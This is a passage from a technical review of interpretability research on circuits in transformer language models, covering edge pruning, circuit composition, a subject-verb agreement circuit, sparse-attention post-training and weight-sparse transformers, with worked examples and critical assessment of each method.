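The user supplies a corrupted version of each prompt, with a small change that alters the correct answer. For an indirect-object sentence, this is the same sentence with other names. The model runs on the corrupted prompt first, and the program stores the output of every component. When a mask removes a connection, the later component receives the earlier one's stored output instead of its normal output. Masks can take intermediate values during training, so the input to component $i$ is

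$$\sum_{j} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right),$$

where $j$ runs over the earlier components, $y_j$ is a component's output on the original prompt, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask.

With this choice of replacement, the circuit only covers how the model processes the difference between the two prompts. Whatever a component outputs on both prompts stays in place when the mask removes its connections, even if later layers depend on it.

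An ordinary transformer can't run with these masks because they give each head its own mixture of inputs, while all heads in a layer normally read the same residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store the output of each earlier component separately and add the outputs up at each input. This takes a lot of memory. Each run on a 13-billion-parameter model took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

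The masks follow the hard concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues, and the model's weights stay frozen. The user sets a target sparsity $t$ instead of a penalty strength. If $s$ is the current sparsity (the share of connections removed), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. It is therefore lower when the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. As long as $s$ is below $t$, both multipliers grow, which increases the pressure to remove connections. The target starts at 0 and rises steadily through most of training.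 Because runs tend to settle slightly below their target, it may end above 1, which is impossible to reach but keeps up the pressure.

With connection masks alone, the search got stuck at low sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component a mask as well. A connection is open only if its own mask and its source component's mask are both open, so the search can drop all the outputs of a useless component at once. After training, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

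On indirect-object sentences from 30 templates, Edge Pruning removed 98.8% of GPT-2 small's connections, and the remaining circuit matched the full model as well as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed. ACDC is an earlier method that tests connections one at a time. With 400 training examples, ACDC took more than 11 hours and Edge Pruning took 49 minutes. Edge Pruning also found exactly the right connections in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

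Repeated runs on GPT-2 small did not return the same circuit, however. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks, keeping the model and prompts the same. The circuits' size and KL divergence hardly varied, but the overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number in either, was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. If the two circuits are the same size, this means that 18% to 33% of the connections in one are missing from the other.

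### Instructions and examples in CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues then used the method on the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True or (not True)) and False". One type of prompt contained an instruction to answer True or False, and the other contained three solved examples. They found a circuit for each type of prompt, and tested both circuits and the connections the two share on both types.

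| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples | Same answer as full model, instruction | Same answer as full model, examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared connections | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

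Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the connections, yet on their own type of prompt they come within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. However, the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 10% of instruction prompts, so it must get some prompts right that the full model gets wrong. The shared connections reach 68.25% accuracy, which is only about 18 points better than guessing at random.

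The 653 shared connections make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 44.6% of the examples circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one connection on average, but this is a weak baseline because any circuit for this task has to read the expression and produce True or False. Repeated runs on one type of prompt would be a better baseline. On the measure used for the GPT-2 seeds, the overlap here is 0.35, below the 0.5 to 0.7 between repeated runs in GPT-2. The two types of prompt may therefore use partly different mechanisms, but it's hard to say how different without repeated runs on CodeLlama.

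A circuit with a thousand connections is still difficult to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that two heads might together compute the value of an expression such as "a or b". In their account, head 16 in layer 8 attends from "or" to "a", then head 24 in layer 10 attends from "b" to "or" and reads what the earlier head wrote there. The attention patterns fit this explanation, but the researchers have not tested it by intervening on the heads.

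### Why head gates gave a different answer

Nam and colleagues concluded from contrastive gating that following instructions and learning from examples use separable heads, while Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the two share much of their mechanism. Both can be right, because switching off a few specialised heads can break one ability and leave the other intact even if the two share nearly everything else.

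The choice of replacement for removed parts may matter even more. If the corrupted prompts for CodeLlama changed only the expression, the instruction and the solved examples were the same in the original and corrupted runs. Components that identify the task from them would then produce much the same output in both runs, and the search could drop their connections from both circuits. The remaining connections would mostly serve to evaluate the expression, which both types of prompt require. This would also explain why the instruction circuit gets 74.5% of the example prompts right without any of the 811 connections found only in the examples circuit. Nam and colleagues instead set the outputs of closed heads to zero, which also removes information about the task.

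The tasks also differ. A model needs the examples to tell whether it should translate a word or give its antonym, but a code model may complete "(True and False) is" correctly without any examples. The finer scale of Edge Pruning can't explain the disagreement, because circuits that share a connection also share the components at both ends. Counting heads instead of connections would not remove that overlap. The best way to find out which of these differences matters would be to run both methods on the same model and prompts, with the same replacement values.

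### Ten string operations and their circuits

In the CodeLlama experiment, it is hard to separate recognising the task from performing it. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used artificial tasks with known relationships instead. They trained a model with 58 million parameters, made up of an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, on ten operations that edit strings. Six of them take one string:

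| Operation | Result for A B C D |
| --- | --- |
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or delete one. The input includes the name of the operation. The trained model was more than 95% accurate on the one-string operations and between 83% and 99% accurate on the two-string operations.

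For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask over the individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. These masks are finer than gates on heads but, unlike those in Edge Pruning, don't distinguish between an output's destinations. Each mask value is a deterministic sigmoid, $\sigma(\beta s)$. During training, $\beta$ grows, making the sigmoid steeper until it is practically an on/off switch. The loss penalizes deviation from the full model's output and adds a penalty for every number that the mask keeps. The mask replaces each number it removes with that number's average over prompts for that operation.

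Each circuit closely reproduced the full model's output on its own operation, scoring between 0.90 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do their operations. On swap prompts, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different results. The higher score mostly reflects the middle of the string, which swapping leaves unchanged.

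The averages may be responsible for part of this result, which looks like a clean, separate copying operation. Every prompt used to compute them contained the word "copy", and Mondorf and colleagues kept the same averages when they tested the circuit on swap prompts. The averages could therefore push the model towards copying even when the prompt asks for a swap. Mondorf and colleagues warn that the parts left out of a circuit affect its behaviour, and they found noticeably different circuits when they replaced removed numbers with zero.

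The overlap between circuits, measured as for Edge Pruning, was between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs. Circuits this large also overlap by chance. The largest keeps 39% of the numbers, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.24, while two that each keep 20% would have an overlap of 0.11. The reverse, swap and shift circuits stand out more clearly, with overlaps between 0.36 and 0.42. But overlap is evidently a poor guide to shared function, because these circuits were worse at each other's operations than many pairs with less overlap. The swap circuit, for example, got only 27% of reverse prompts right.

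Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every number that either circuit keeps. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do the echo task, but the merged circuit did it with 78% accuracy. Merging the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on the shift task.

It's doubtful that these are composite operations. Applying repeat and then reverse to A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D. One could describe echo as copying the string and then starting to reverse it, but the merged circuit would also have to stop after one letter. A simpler explanation is that the full model can already do echo, and adding parts to any circuit makes it more like the full model. Adding an equally large random set of numbers to the repeat circuit would test this.

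Merging also damaged existing abilities. The reverse circuit was 96% accurate on the reverse operation, but merging it with the swap circuit produced a circuit that was only 45% accurate on that operation. If the circuits were independent modules, the merged circuit should have kept both operations. Mondorf and colleagues report "some degree of modularity", which seems fair for a small model trained on one dataset.

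### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1B learns to do this. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads each, and snapshots from throughout its training are public. The researchers also studied ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, that differ only in their random seeds.

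They measured an agreement gap $G$, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. A component's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when its average output replaces its actual output. For sufficiency, they copied the component's values from a source sentence $s$ that differs only in the number of the subject ("The keys…") into the run on a base sentence $b$ ("The key…"):

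$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{\text{swapped}}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

If the gap is 3.48 on the base sentence and −3.48 on the source sentence, and the swap changes the base sentence's gap to −2.29, sufficiency is 83%. This is activation patching with the rest of the model intact, so a high score doesn't mean the component can do the task alone.

Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement early. It was 99.0% accurate by step 2,000 of 143,000, and 94.8% accurate at the end. But the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb kept changing. The table gives the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of three heads. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

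| Training step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The MLP neurons (single units in the MLP layers) that process the subject's number also came to act mainly through a different head. Yao and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect disappeared when they blocked one head. Most of the effect passed through L15 H7 early in training and through L13 H7 later. The number of neurons at the subject's position needed for at least 50% necessity and sufficiency fell from about 555 to about 31. Carrying grammatical number is thus a recognisable operation throughout training, but a label such as "agreement head" only holds for a particular snapshot. In the smaller model, the main head changed in six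 of the ten runs and stayed the same in the other four.

### Eighteen neurons, one head and one direction

For the final snapshot, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit around L13 H7. They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on agreement and added a few by hand, for a total of 21 candidates. They then removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal mattered least.

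Ten of the remaining 18 neurons act at the subject, in layers before the head. They respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. L13 H7 carries this signal to the position before the verb, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb's probability. Three push the model towards the correct form and five push it away from that form, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of all five with their averages widened the agreement gap by 24.7%.

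The circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency is 83%. Including every MLP neuron in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises these only to 83% and 88%. Yao and colleagues also replaced the activity of all those other neurons with values from random sentences, and the agreement gap barely changed, even when the random sentence's subject differed in number. But they don't regard the circuit as the model's complete mechanism. It leaves out L15 H2 and the neurons at the preposition, which also carry some of the signal, and the MLP in the model's first layer, which may construct the number feature. They also made many choices by hand, so their procedure would not be straightforward to apply to another task.

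The head's mixture of values has 256 entries, but agreement depends almost entirely on one direction among them. Yao and colleagues trained a unit vector $v$ so that swapping only the component along it would change the verb:

$$r' = r_b + \big((r_s - r_b) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

Here $r_b$ and $r_s$ are the head's mixtures on the base and source sentences. Swapping this one component gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for swapping the whole head and −3% for swapping the other 255 dimensions. Training can find a direction that changes the output even if the model doesn't normally use it, but the −3% result suggests that the signal wasn't somewhere else in the head. One direction is also about what one would expect for a property with two values. The head may use the remaining dimensions for other jobs, in which case the separable operation is smaller than the head.

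### New sentences and natural text

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with sentences like "The guard near the doctors", using 16 nouns as subjects. They then tested it on other structures and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, for which they wrote versions with the opposite grammatical number.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
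| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs. These results are better evidence of a general operation than the CodeLlama circuits are, because the test sentences vary in structure and vocabulary while the circuit stays fixed. But they cover only English and one grammatical rule, and the test of the single direction used only the original sentence structure.

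Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42%. The full model still strongly preferred the correct verb in these sentences. After the swap, it preferred the original verb by a gap of 0.56, whereas a swap without the adverb reversed the preference. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons before the verb only work when the preceding word is a noun. They suggest checking this by keeping the subject neurons and the head fixed and searching for other neurons that influence the verb after an adverb.

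## Penalising attention edges in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) continue training the model with a penalty on every attention edge it uses, so that most heads end up reading from very few positions. This changes the model's weights, whereas the gates on heads and the masks on connections leave the weights frozen and have the same value at every position in a text. They applied the method to GPT-2 small and to OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

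### A gate on every attention edge

Besides computing an attention score from the dot product of a query and a key, a head now uses it to set the probability that a gate on that edge is open:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the Bernoulli draw gives 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The head computes its softmax weights as usual and then multiplies each one by its gate:

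$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) v_j.$$

The gates are exactly zero or one in the forward pass, while gradients pass through the Gumbel-softmax approximation. The gates add no new parameters, so training can start from an existing model's weights.

Suppose a head with keys of length 64 computes these dot products for three positions (the numbers are invented):

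| Position | Dot product | Score | Softmax weight | Chance that the gate is open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 0.936 | over 0.9999 |
| 2 | −8 | −1 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | −16 | −2 | 0.017 | 0.0000001 |

The head almost always passes on 0.936 of the first value vector and nothing from the other two. It doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so they can add up to less than one.

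The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the gates depend on the dot products themselves. Subtracting 24 from all three dot products leaves the softmax weights unchanged but closes all three gates, so the head writes nothing, which an ordinary head can't do. Any part of the score that is the same for every key cancels in the softmax, so it has no effect in an ordinary head. With gates, it can switch the head off for one query position and on for another.

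### Holding the loss at a target

The expected number of open edges in a head is the sum of the gate probabilities, $\mathbb{E}[|A|] = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$. This is a smooth function of the queries and keys, so gradient descent can lower it. Draye and colleagues minimise the total over all layers while requiring the ordinary next-token loss, the cross-entropy (CE), to stay at or below a target $\tau$:

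$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[ \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[|A_l|] + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau) \Big].$$

Training alternates between updating the model's weights $\theta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$. While the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training concentrates on prediction. Once the loss falls below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and the edge penalty has more influence. The pressure to close edges therefore increases until the model starts to predict worse, and then keeps the model near that point. When OLMo's loss jumped about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure eased automatically and the model recovered.

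Edge Pruning also has multipliers that adjust automatically, but its user fixes the share of connections to remove, not the resulting loss. Draye and colleagues' method has the user fix the loss instead, and the model's sparsity is known only after training. It also adds a distillation term, which penalises differences between the sparse model's predictions and the original model's.

The researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights on texts of 64 tokens, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with the original 3.48. For OLMo-7B, the target was 2.29 and the original loss 2.24. They trained it on texts of 512 tokens using LoRA, which trains a compact addition to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. Training took about two weeks for each model, on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo-7B.

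### Origin in a model of moving objects

Three members of the team, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), had already developed the gates in *SPARTAN* for a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Each token in it represents an object, such as a ball or a paddle, and an open edge means that one object influences another at that moment. They argue that ordinary attention weights are a poor guide to influence, because the network can use an object that has a small weight and ignore one that has a large weight. No threshold on the weights is sure to separate the objects it uses from those it ignores. If each open edge adds to the loss, training favours closing those that don't help prediction.

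A strong fixed penalty made the model close every edge, so Lei and colleagues introduced the loss target, which they set to the loss of a fully connected model.

In a simulator, researchers know which objects affect each other, so Lei and colleagues could count how many edges they would have to add or remove to turn the learned graph into the true one. They gave the ordinary transformer an advantage by choosing the threshold that suited it best.

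| Scene | Gated model | Ordinary transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong with altered physics | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE, a two-dimensional physics simulator | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Recorded road traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 |

The gated model predicted about as well as the ordinary one in all three. For traffic, the reference graph came from human labels, which Lei and colleagues call subjective. The two simulators provide the best available evidence that penalising edges can uncover real dependencies. For language models, nobody has a true graph to compare against. The simulated objects also came separated, whereas after a language model's first layer, a token's vector contains information from other positions. An edge to one token may therefore carry information about several.

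There is another difference between the two penalties. Information can travel from one object to another through a third, so Lei and colleagues penalise paths across all layers. With $A^l$ as the matrix of open edges in layer $l$ and $I$ as the identity matrix, they count paths with the product

$$\bar{A} = (A^L + I) \cdots (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I),$$

whereas Draye and colleagues add up the edges in each layer. Suppose five positions all need information from the same ten words. Reading the words directly takes 50 edges, which make 50 paths. Alternatively, one position could collect from all ten words and the five could read from it in the next layer. This takes only 15 edges but makes 65 paths, since each of the five positions now has a path to the collecting position and to all ten words.

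The path penalty favours direct reading in this example, and the edge penalty strongly favours the relay. A model trained with the edge penalty may therefore gather information at a few positions, which would make it harder to tell which word mattered. Counting paths as well as edges in the sparse GPT-2 would show whether this happened.

### How few edges remain

Training ended with losses of 3.501 for GPT-2 and 2.287 for OLMo. On held-out text, the average head used 0.22% of its attention edges in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. Draye and colleagues do not say which edges they count in the total. A head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 edges if only those to the current and earlier positions count, and 4,096 if those hidden by the causal mask also count.

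| | GPT-2 (64 tokens) | OLMo-7B (512 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of edges in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Edges per head, if the total excludes masked pairs | 4.6 | 578 |
| Edges per head, if the total includes all pairs | 9.0 | 1,153 |
| Edges per head and query position | 0.07 or 0.14 | 1.1 or 2.3 |

Either way, a head in the sparse GPT-2 is inactive at most positions. Per query position, a head in OLMo reads about 16 times as many tokens as a head in GPT-2, even though the two percentages are similar. These figures are averages that a few very active heads could dominate, and they are based on the assumption that the test texts are as long as the training texts.

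Draye and colleagues say that the original loss is retained, although their targets allowed it to rise a little. An increase of 0.02 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2%, and OLMo's increase lowers it by nearly 5%. The sparse model scored close to the original on every task in a subset of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers used.

Sparsity could harm GPT-2's performance more than the comparison suggests, because the original GPT-2 did not get the extra 1.2 million training steps on 64-token texts. A dense model with the same extra training would be a better baseline, and it might well get below 3.48. This matters less for OLMo, because Draye and colleagues used OLMo's original training dataset.

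### Top-k and entmax attention

Top-k attention also produces exact zeros, by keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring keys for each query. Draye and colleagues object that a good $k$ is hard to choose and that every head has to use the same $k$ in every context.

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced the softmax with a function called α-entmax, which turns scores $s_j$ into weights

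$$p_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)\, s_j - t\,\big]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, and the threshold $t$ is chosen so that the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax. At $\alpha = 2$, it cuts off low scores sharply. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. With $\alpha = 2$, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

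Correia and colleagues trained translation models from scratch and let each head learn its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The BLEU score rose from 26.02 to 26.93 for English to German and by less than 0.2 for three other language pairs. Some heads became easier to recognise. One usually attended to the current token but, when a word was split into pieces, spread its attention over the pieces, more consistently than any head in the softmax model. But a head that linked question words to question marks settled on $\alpha = 1.05$, which is nearly softmax, and attention in the decoder stayed denser than in the encoder. Correia and colleagues suspect that a decoder can ignore fewer words because it sees only earlier ones. GPT-2 and OLMo are both decoders, yet they worked with very few edges. The translation models' training included no penalty on edges, so it did little to push them towards using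 as few as possible.

Entmax weights add up to one, so every query keeps at least one edge, as with top-k. With 64 tokens, that is at least 64 of the 2,080 edges, or 3.1%. The sparse GPT-2 uses about one fourteenth of that share, so neither method could make GPT-2 that sparse. In OLMo, one edge per query would be 0.39% of the edges, slightly below the 0.44% that Draye and colleagues reached. Their case against top-k in OLMo therefore depends on heads needing different numbers of edges in different contexts, which seems likely.

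### Addition and copying

Draye and colleagues show their aim most clearly in a small experiment. They trained two transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer, and applied a fixed penalty on edges to one of them. Both predicted the sums correctly. In the ordinary model, attention spread over nearly all positions and was difficult to interpret. The sparse model followed much the same steps as a person doing the sum on paper: in its first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the corresponding digits of the two numbers, and its second layer computed any carry.

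The team searched for circuits in the language models with activation patching. They replaced each head's activation, one head at a time, with its activation on a corrupted prompt, and ranked the heads by the effect on the logit difference. They then added heads to the circuit in rank order, with the rest frozen at zero or at their average, until it recovered 90% of the logit difference. For each model, they reported whichever of the two replacements gave the smaller circuit.

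One prompt gives a string of 18 letters, then repeats it without the last letter, which the model has to supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for this and the sparse one needed 9. Most of the 9 showed a clean induction pattern, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

They repeated the search on two tasks for each model, with 20 prompts per task. They tested GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and on completing an end year that must be later than the start year. They tested OLMo on longer indirect-object prompts and on filling in a function's argument name in the documentation. To reach 90%, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

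Some of the reduction in circuit edges is expected, because a circuit can't contain edges that the model has closed. The penalty had already cut GPT-2's edges by a factor of about 450 and OLMo's by about 230. If the proportions are similar on these prompts, the circuits' edges fell by a smaller factor than the models' did, so the circuits make up a larger share of the edges that are left. The reduction in heads is smaller, but it is better evidence of simplification because the penalty isn't applied to the number of heads.

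The search method may also exaggerate the difference. Ranking heads one at a time is a crude way to find a small circuit, especially in a model with backup heads that compensate for one another. The 61 heads are therefore an upper limit on what the original GPT-2 needs for copying. Draye and colleagues reasonably present the copying result as evidence that sparsity helps simple ranking methods. Running a better search method, such as Edge Pruning, on both models would show how much of the difference remains.

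The one exception was the task with years, where the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when Draye and colleagues averaged each head's importance over all prompts and used a single ranking. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different instances of that task. If so, its circuits are smaller for any one sentence but less general, and someone who described the heads on one prompt might have to start again on the next.

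### Tracing features through the heads

A circuit of heads and edges shows where information travels but not what it is about, so Draye and colleagues also used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a more interpretable substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The team trained one for each version of GPT-2, with 24,576 features per layer, but not for OLMo, which would have required too much compute.

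From these features one can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how strongly each feature influences later features and the final prediction. The influence of one feature on another is

$$a = f^\top J\, g,$$

where $f$ is the direction that the first feature writes and $g$ is the direction that the second one reads. The matrix $J$ describes how a small change at the first feature's position reaches the second, with the attention weights and all other non-linear steps held fixed. To find out how much of this influence a particular head carries, the researchers blocked the head, which gives a different matrix $J_h$, and took the difference, $f^\top J\, g - f^\top J_h\, g$. They did the same for individual attention edges.

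In an ordinary model, dozens of heads may carry a single link between two features. Across ten graphs, the sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer attention edges to account for 90% of a link. Analysing each graph also took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed edges carry exactly nothing and can be skipped.

The most detailed example uses the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*. After pruning, 82 of 459 features remained. Most belonged to four groups: opposition, large size, text in quotation marks, and the predicted word "small". The features for large size linked directly to "small", and five attention edges accounted for 80% of the influence along those links. All five ran from the last position back to "large", and they worked in parallel. In the original GPT-2, more than 40 heads shared this function.

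Draye and colleagues then looked at which features made the heads attend to "large". The queries at the last position depended mainly on the features for quotation marks, and the keys at "large" depended on the features for large size and opposition. (The paper's table for one of these heads swaps the query and key labels, since a query has to come from the position that is attending.) So a head at the opening quotation mark attends to a word that the text has marked for reversal, here "large", and raises the probability of "small". This agrees with an earlier analysis that split a dense model's attention scores into features on a similar prompt.

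The account is plausible for one prompt, but it rests on attribution. Changing "large" to "hot" and checking whether the same five heads promote "cold" would show whether they reverse words in general. Another open question is how the reversal depends on the word "opposite". A head's OV circuit applies the same matrix to whatever it reads, so the head can treat "large" differently in this sentence only if an earlier layer has added information about opposition at that position. The opposition features in the keys suggest that this happens.

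### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Attribution graphs depend on the transcoder working in the same way as the layers it replaces. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this in a small model that computes Boolean functions, where the true steps are known. The cross-layer transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this.

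For example, suppose the first MLP layer computes whether $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the second layer combines that result with $c$ to check whether all three are 1. A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. A cross-layer transcoder can instead have one first-layer feature for "all three are 1" and another for "$a$ and $b$ but not $c$". Either feature can supply the first layer's output, and the "all three are 1" feature can also write the second layer's output directly. Only one of these features is active at a time, so a penalty on active features favours this version, even though it leaves out the second step.

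The same paper has preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer transcoders sometimes give a very different account of a behaviour than ordinary transcoders, which replace each layer separately.

This affects some of Draye and colleagues' results more than others. The transcoders replace only the MLPs, so the closed attention edges in the sparse model are closed whatever features one uses. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-2 may also hold up, since training favoured shortcuts in both transcoders in the same way. The account of the "opposite" prompt is more vulnerable. A direct link from "large" to "small", with all the heads working in parallel, is the kind of shallow circuit that a shortcut would produce if the real computation passed through several MLP layers. Training ordinary transcoders on the sparse GPT-2 and drawing the same graph would be a good check.

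### Whether the sparse model still computes the same way

The main objection to using a sparse model to explain the original is that training may have replaced the computation instead of uncovering it. Draye and colleagues trained every weight in GPT-2, and in OLMo they adjusted the MLPs as well as the heads. Adding the gates disturbed both models, which had to recover their performance over the first training steps. The loss target and the distillation term compare only predictions, and the two addition models show that a transformer can produce the same answers with very different attention.

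Some mechanisms did carry over to the sparse model, such as the use of induction heads for copying. But the same kind of head may be elsewhere in the sparse model or receive information through a different path, so a circuit found there is at best a hypothesis about the original. One could test it by ablating the same heads in the original model and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

The objection no longer applies if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation then describes the model they are running. It then matters more whether the sparse model is good enough. The training texts were 64 tokens long, which is a few sentences, while GPT-2 can normally process 1,024 tokens. Draye and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with very dense or long-range attention need more study, as do larger models.

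Exact zeros can help with long texts. Vasylenko and Pitorro (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used entmax with a learned temperature, which lets attention vary between sparse and dense. On synthetic tasks, their models handled texts up to 1,000 times longer than those in training, and in language modelling they retrieved information better than softmax models at 8 times the training length. Draye and colleagues' gates are unlikely to give the same benefit because they act after the softmax. Entmax removes irrelevant positions before it normalises the weights to add up to one, so the relevant positions get their share. With the gates, a position that gets under 1% of the attention because 999 others share the rest still gets under 1% after the gates on the others close. The model would have to learn larger differences between scores to compensate.

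A circuit's size is also only a proxy for how easily people can understand it. The penalty depends only on the number of edges, whatever information they carry. Each edge in GPT-2 passes on a value vector with 64 entries, so training could lower the penalty by putting more information into each remaining edge, or by shifting computation from the heads to the MLPs. A better measure would be whether someone who has studied a head on some prompts can predict what it does on new ones. The task with years suggests that such predictions would be harder than the size of the circuits implies.

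Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with the edge penalty from the start would develop different or simpler circuits. Among other extensions, they propose combining their method with weight sparsity, which would also limit what a head can read and write along each edge.

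## Training transformers with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limit the number of non-zero weights instead of the number of attention edges. They trained small models from scratch on Python code, and in the sparsest of them only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each part of a head connects to so few other parts that a person can trace its connections by hand.

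### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream with 2,048 entries and a context of 256 tokens. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of non-zero weights is the same in every matrix.

Suppose a matrix has weights of 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only two can be nonzero. The program sets 0.2 and 0.1 to zero, but the next training step still updates all four weights. A zeroed weight returns if its update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that would otherwise stay. The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training, so weights can replace one another before the limit becomes tight.

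This method fixes the number of non-zero weights directly, so there is no penalty to tune. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language-modelling task, but the gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

Two additions help the models make better use of their sparse weights. Each model has a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most places inside the attention and MLP layers.

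### Why single channels become readable

A head in most of these models has queries, keys and values with 16 entries each, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The attention score is a sum with one term per channel:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_c q_{ic}\, k_{jc}.$$

In a dense model, the individual terms of an attention score have no particular meaning, because a head's queries and keys can be rotated together without changing any score, and so can the residual stream. Ordinary training does little to favor one rotation over another.

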